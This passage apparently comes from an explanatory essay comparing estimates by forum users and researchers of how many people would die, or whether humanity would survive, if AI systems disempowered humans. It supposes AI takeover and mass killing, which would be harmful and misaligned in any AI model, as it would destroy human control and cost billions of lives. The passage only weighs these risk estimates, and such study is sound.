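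A forum user called Linch, commenting under Hutchinson's *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* (2026), similarly finds a death rate of about 35% implausible and considers rates below 5% or above 95% more likely. This is compatible with Greenblatt's averages, since an average of 35% could mean that nearly everyone dies in about a third of cases and hardly anyone dies in the rest.

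MacAskill was more hopeful in the same discussion. He put the chance that humans would still exist after 2100, if AI disempowered them, at more than 50% and maybe 80% or more. His main reason is that present civilization uses only about one part in ten trillion of the Solar System's resources, so a tiny fraction of AIs with a tiny motive could keep some humans alive. That comparison leaves out the delay, and the argument is weaker if the AIs are racing and can't make agreements. His estimate also covers only the survival of the species, so it would count a future in which a thousand people survived in a space station and almost everyone now alive had died.

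In the forum polls, twelve people estimated the chance of mass loss of life if someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do most of what people can. The median was 15%. That can't be compared directly with the other figures, because AGI might not lead to a takeover. Greenblatt's numbers must be multiplied by the chance that AIs take over to give an overall risk. If that chance were 20%, his 25% for extinction would become 5%, before counting any other causes of extinction.

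All these numbers are judgments, and the arithmetic can show what follows from them but can't test whether they are true. Nobody has observed an AI takeover, so there are no past cases to check them against. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that there is no scientific way to work out the odds of AI killing off humanity. One commenter on Soares's post first gave a 50% chance that a takeover would kill more than 99% of people, then about a third, and later 20%. Greenblatt calls his own notes "pretty low-effort".

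Greenblatt and Christiano both think the exact figure should have little effect on how seriously people take the risk. Christiano considers the chance of billions of deaths unacceptable whether it is 10%, 50% or 90%. Shulman thinks accuracy still matters, because most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. He compares exaggerated warnings to false claims by climate activists that missing the latest emissions target will soon kill everyone.
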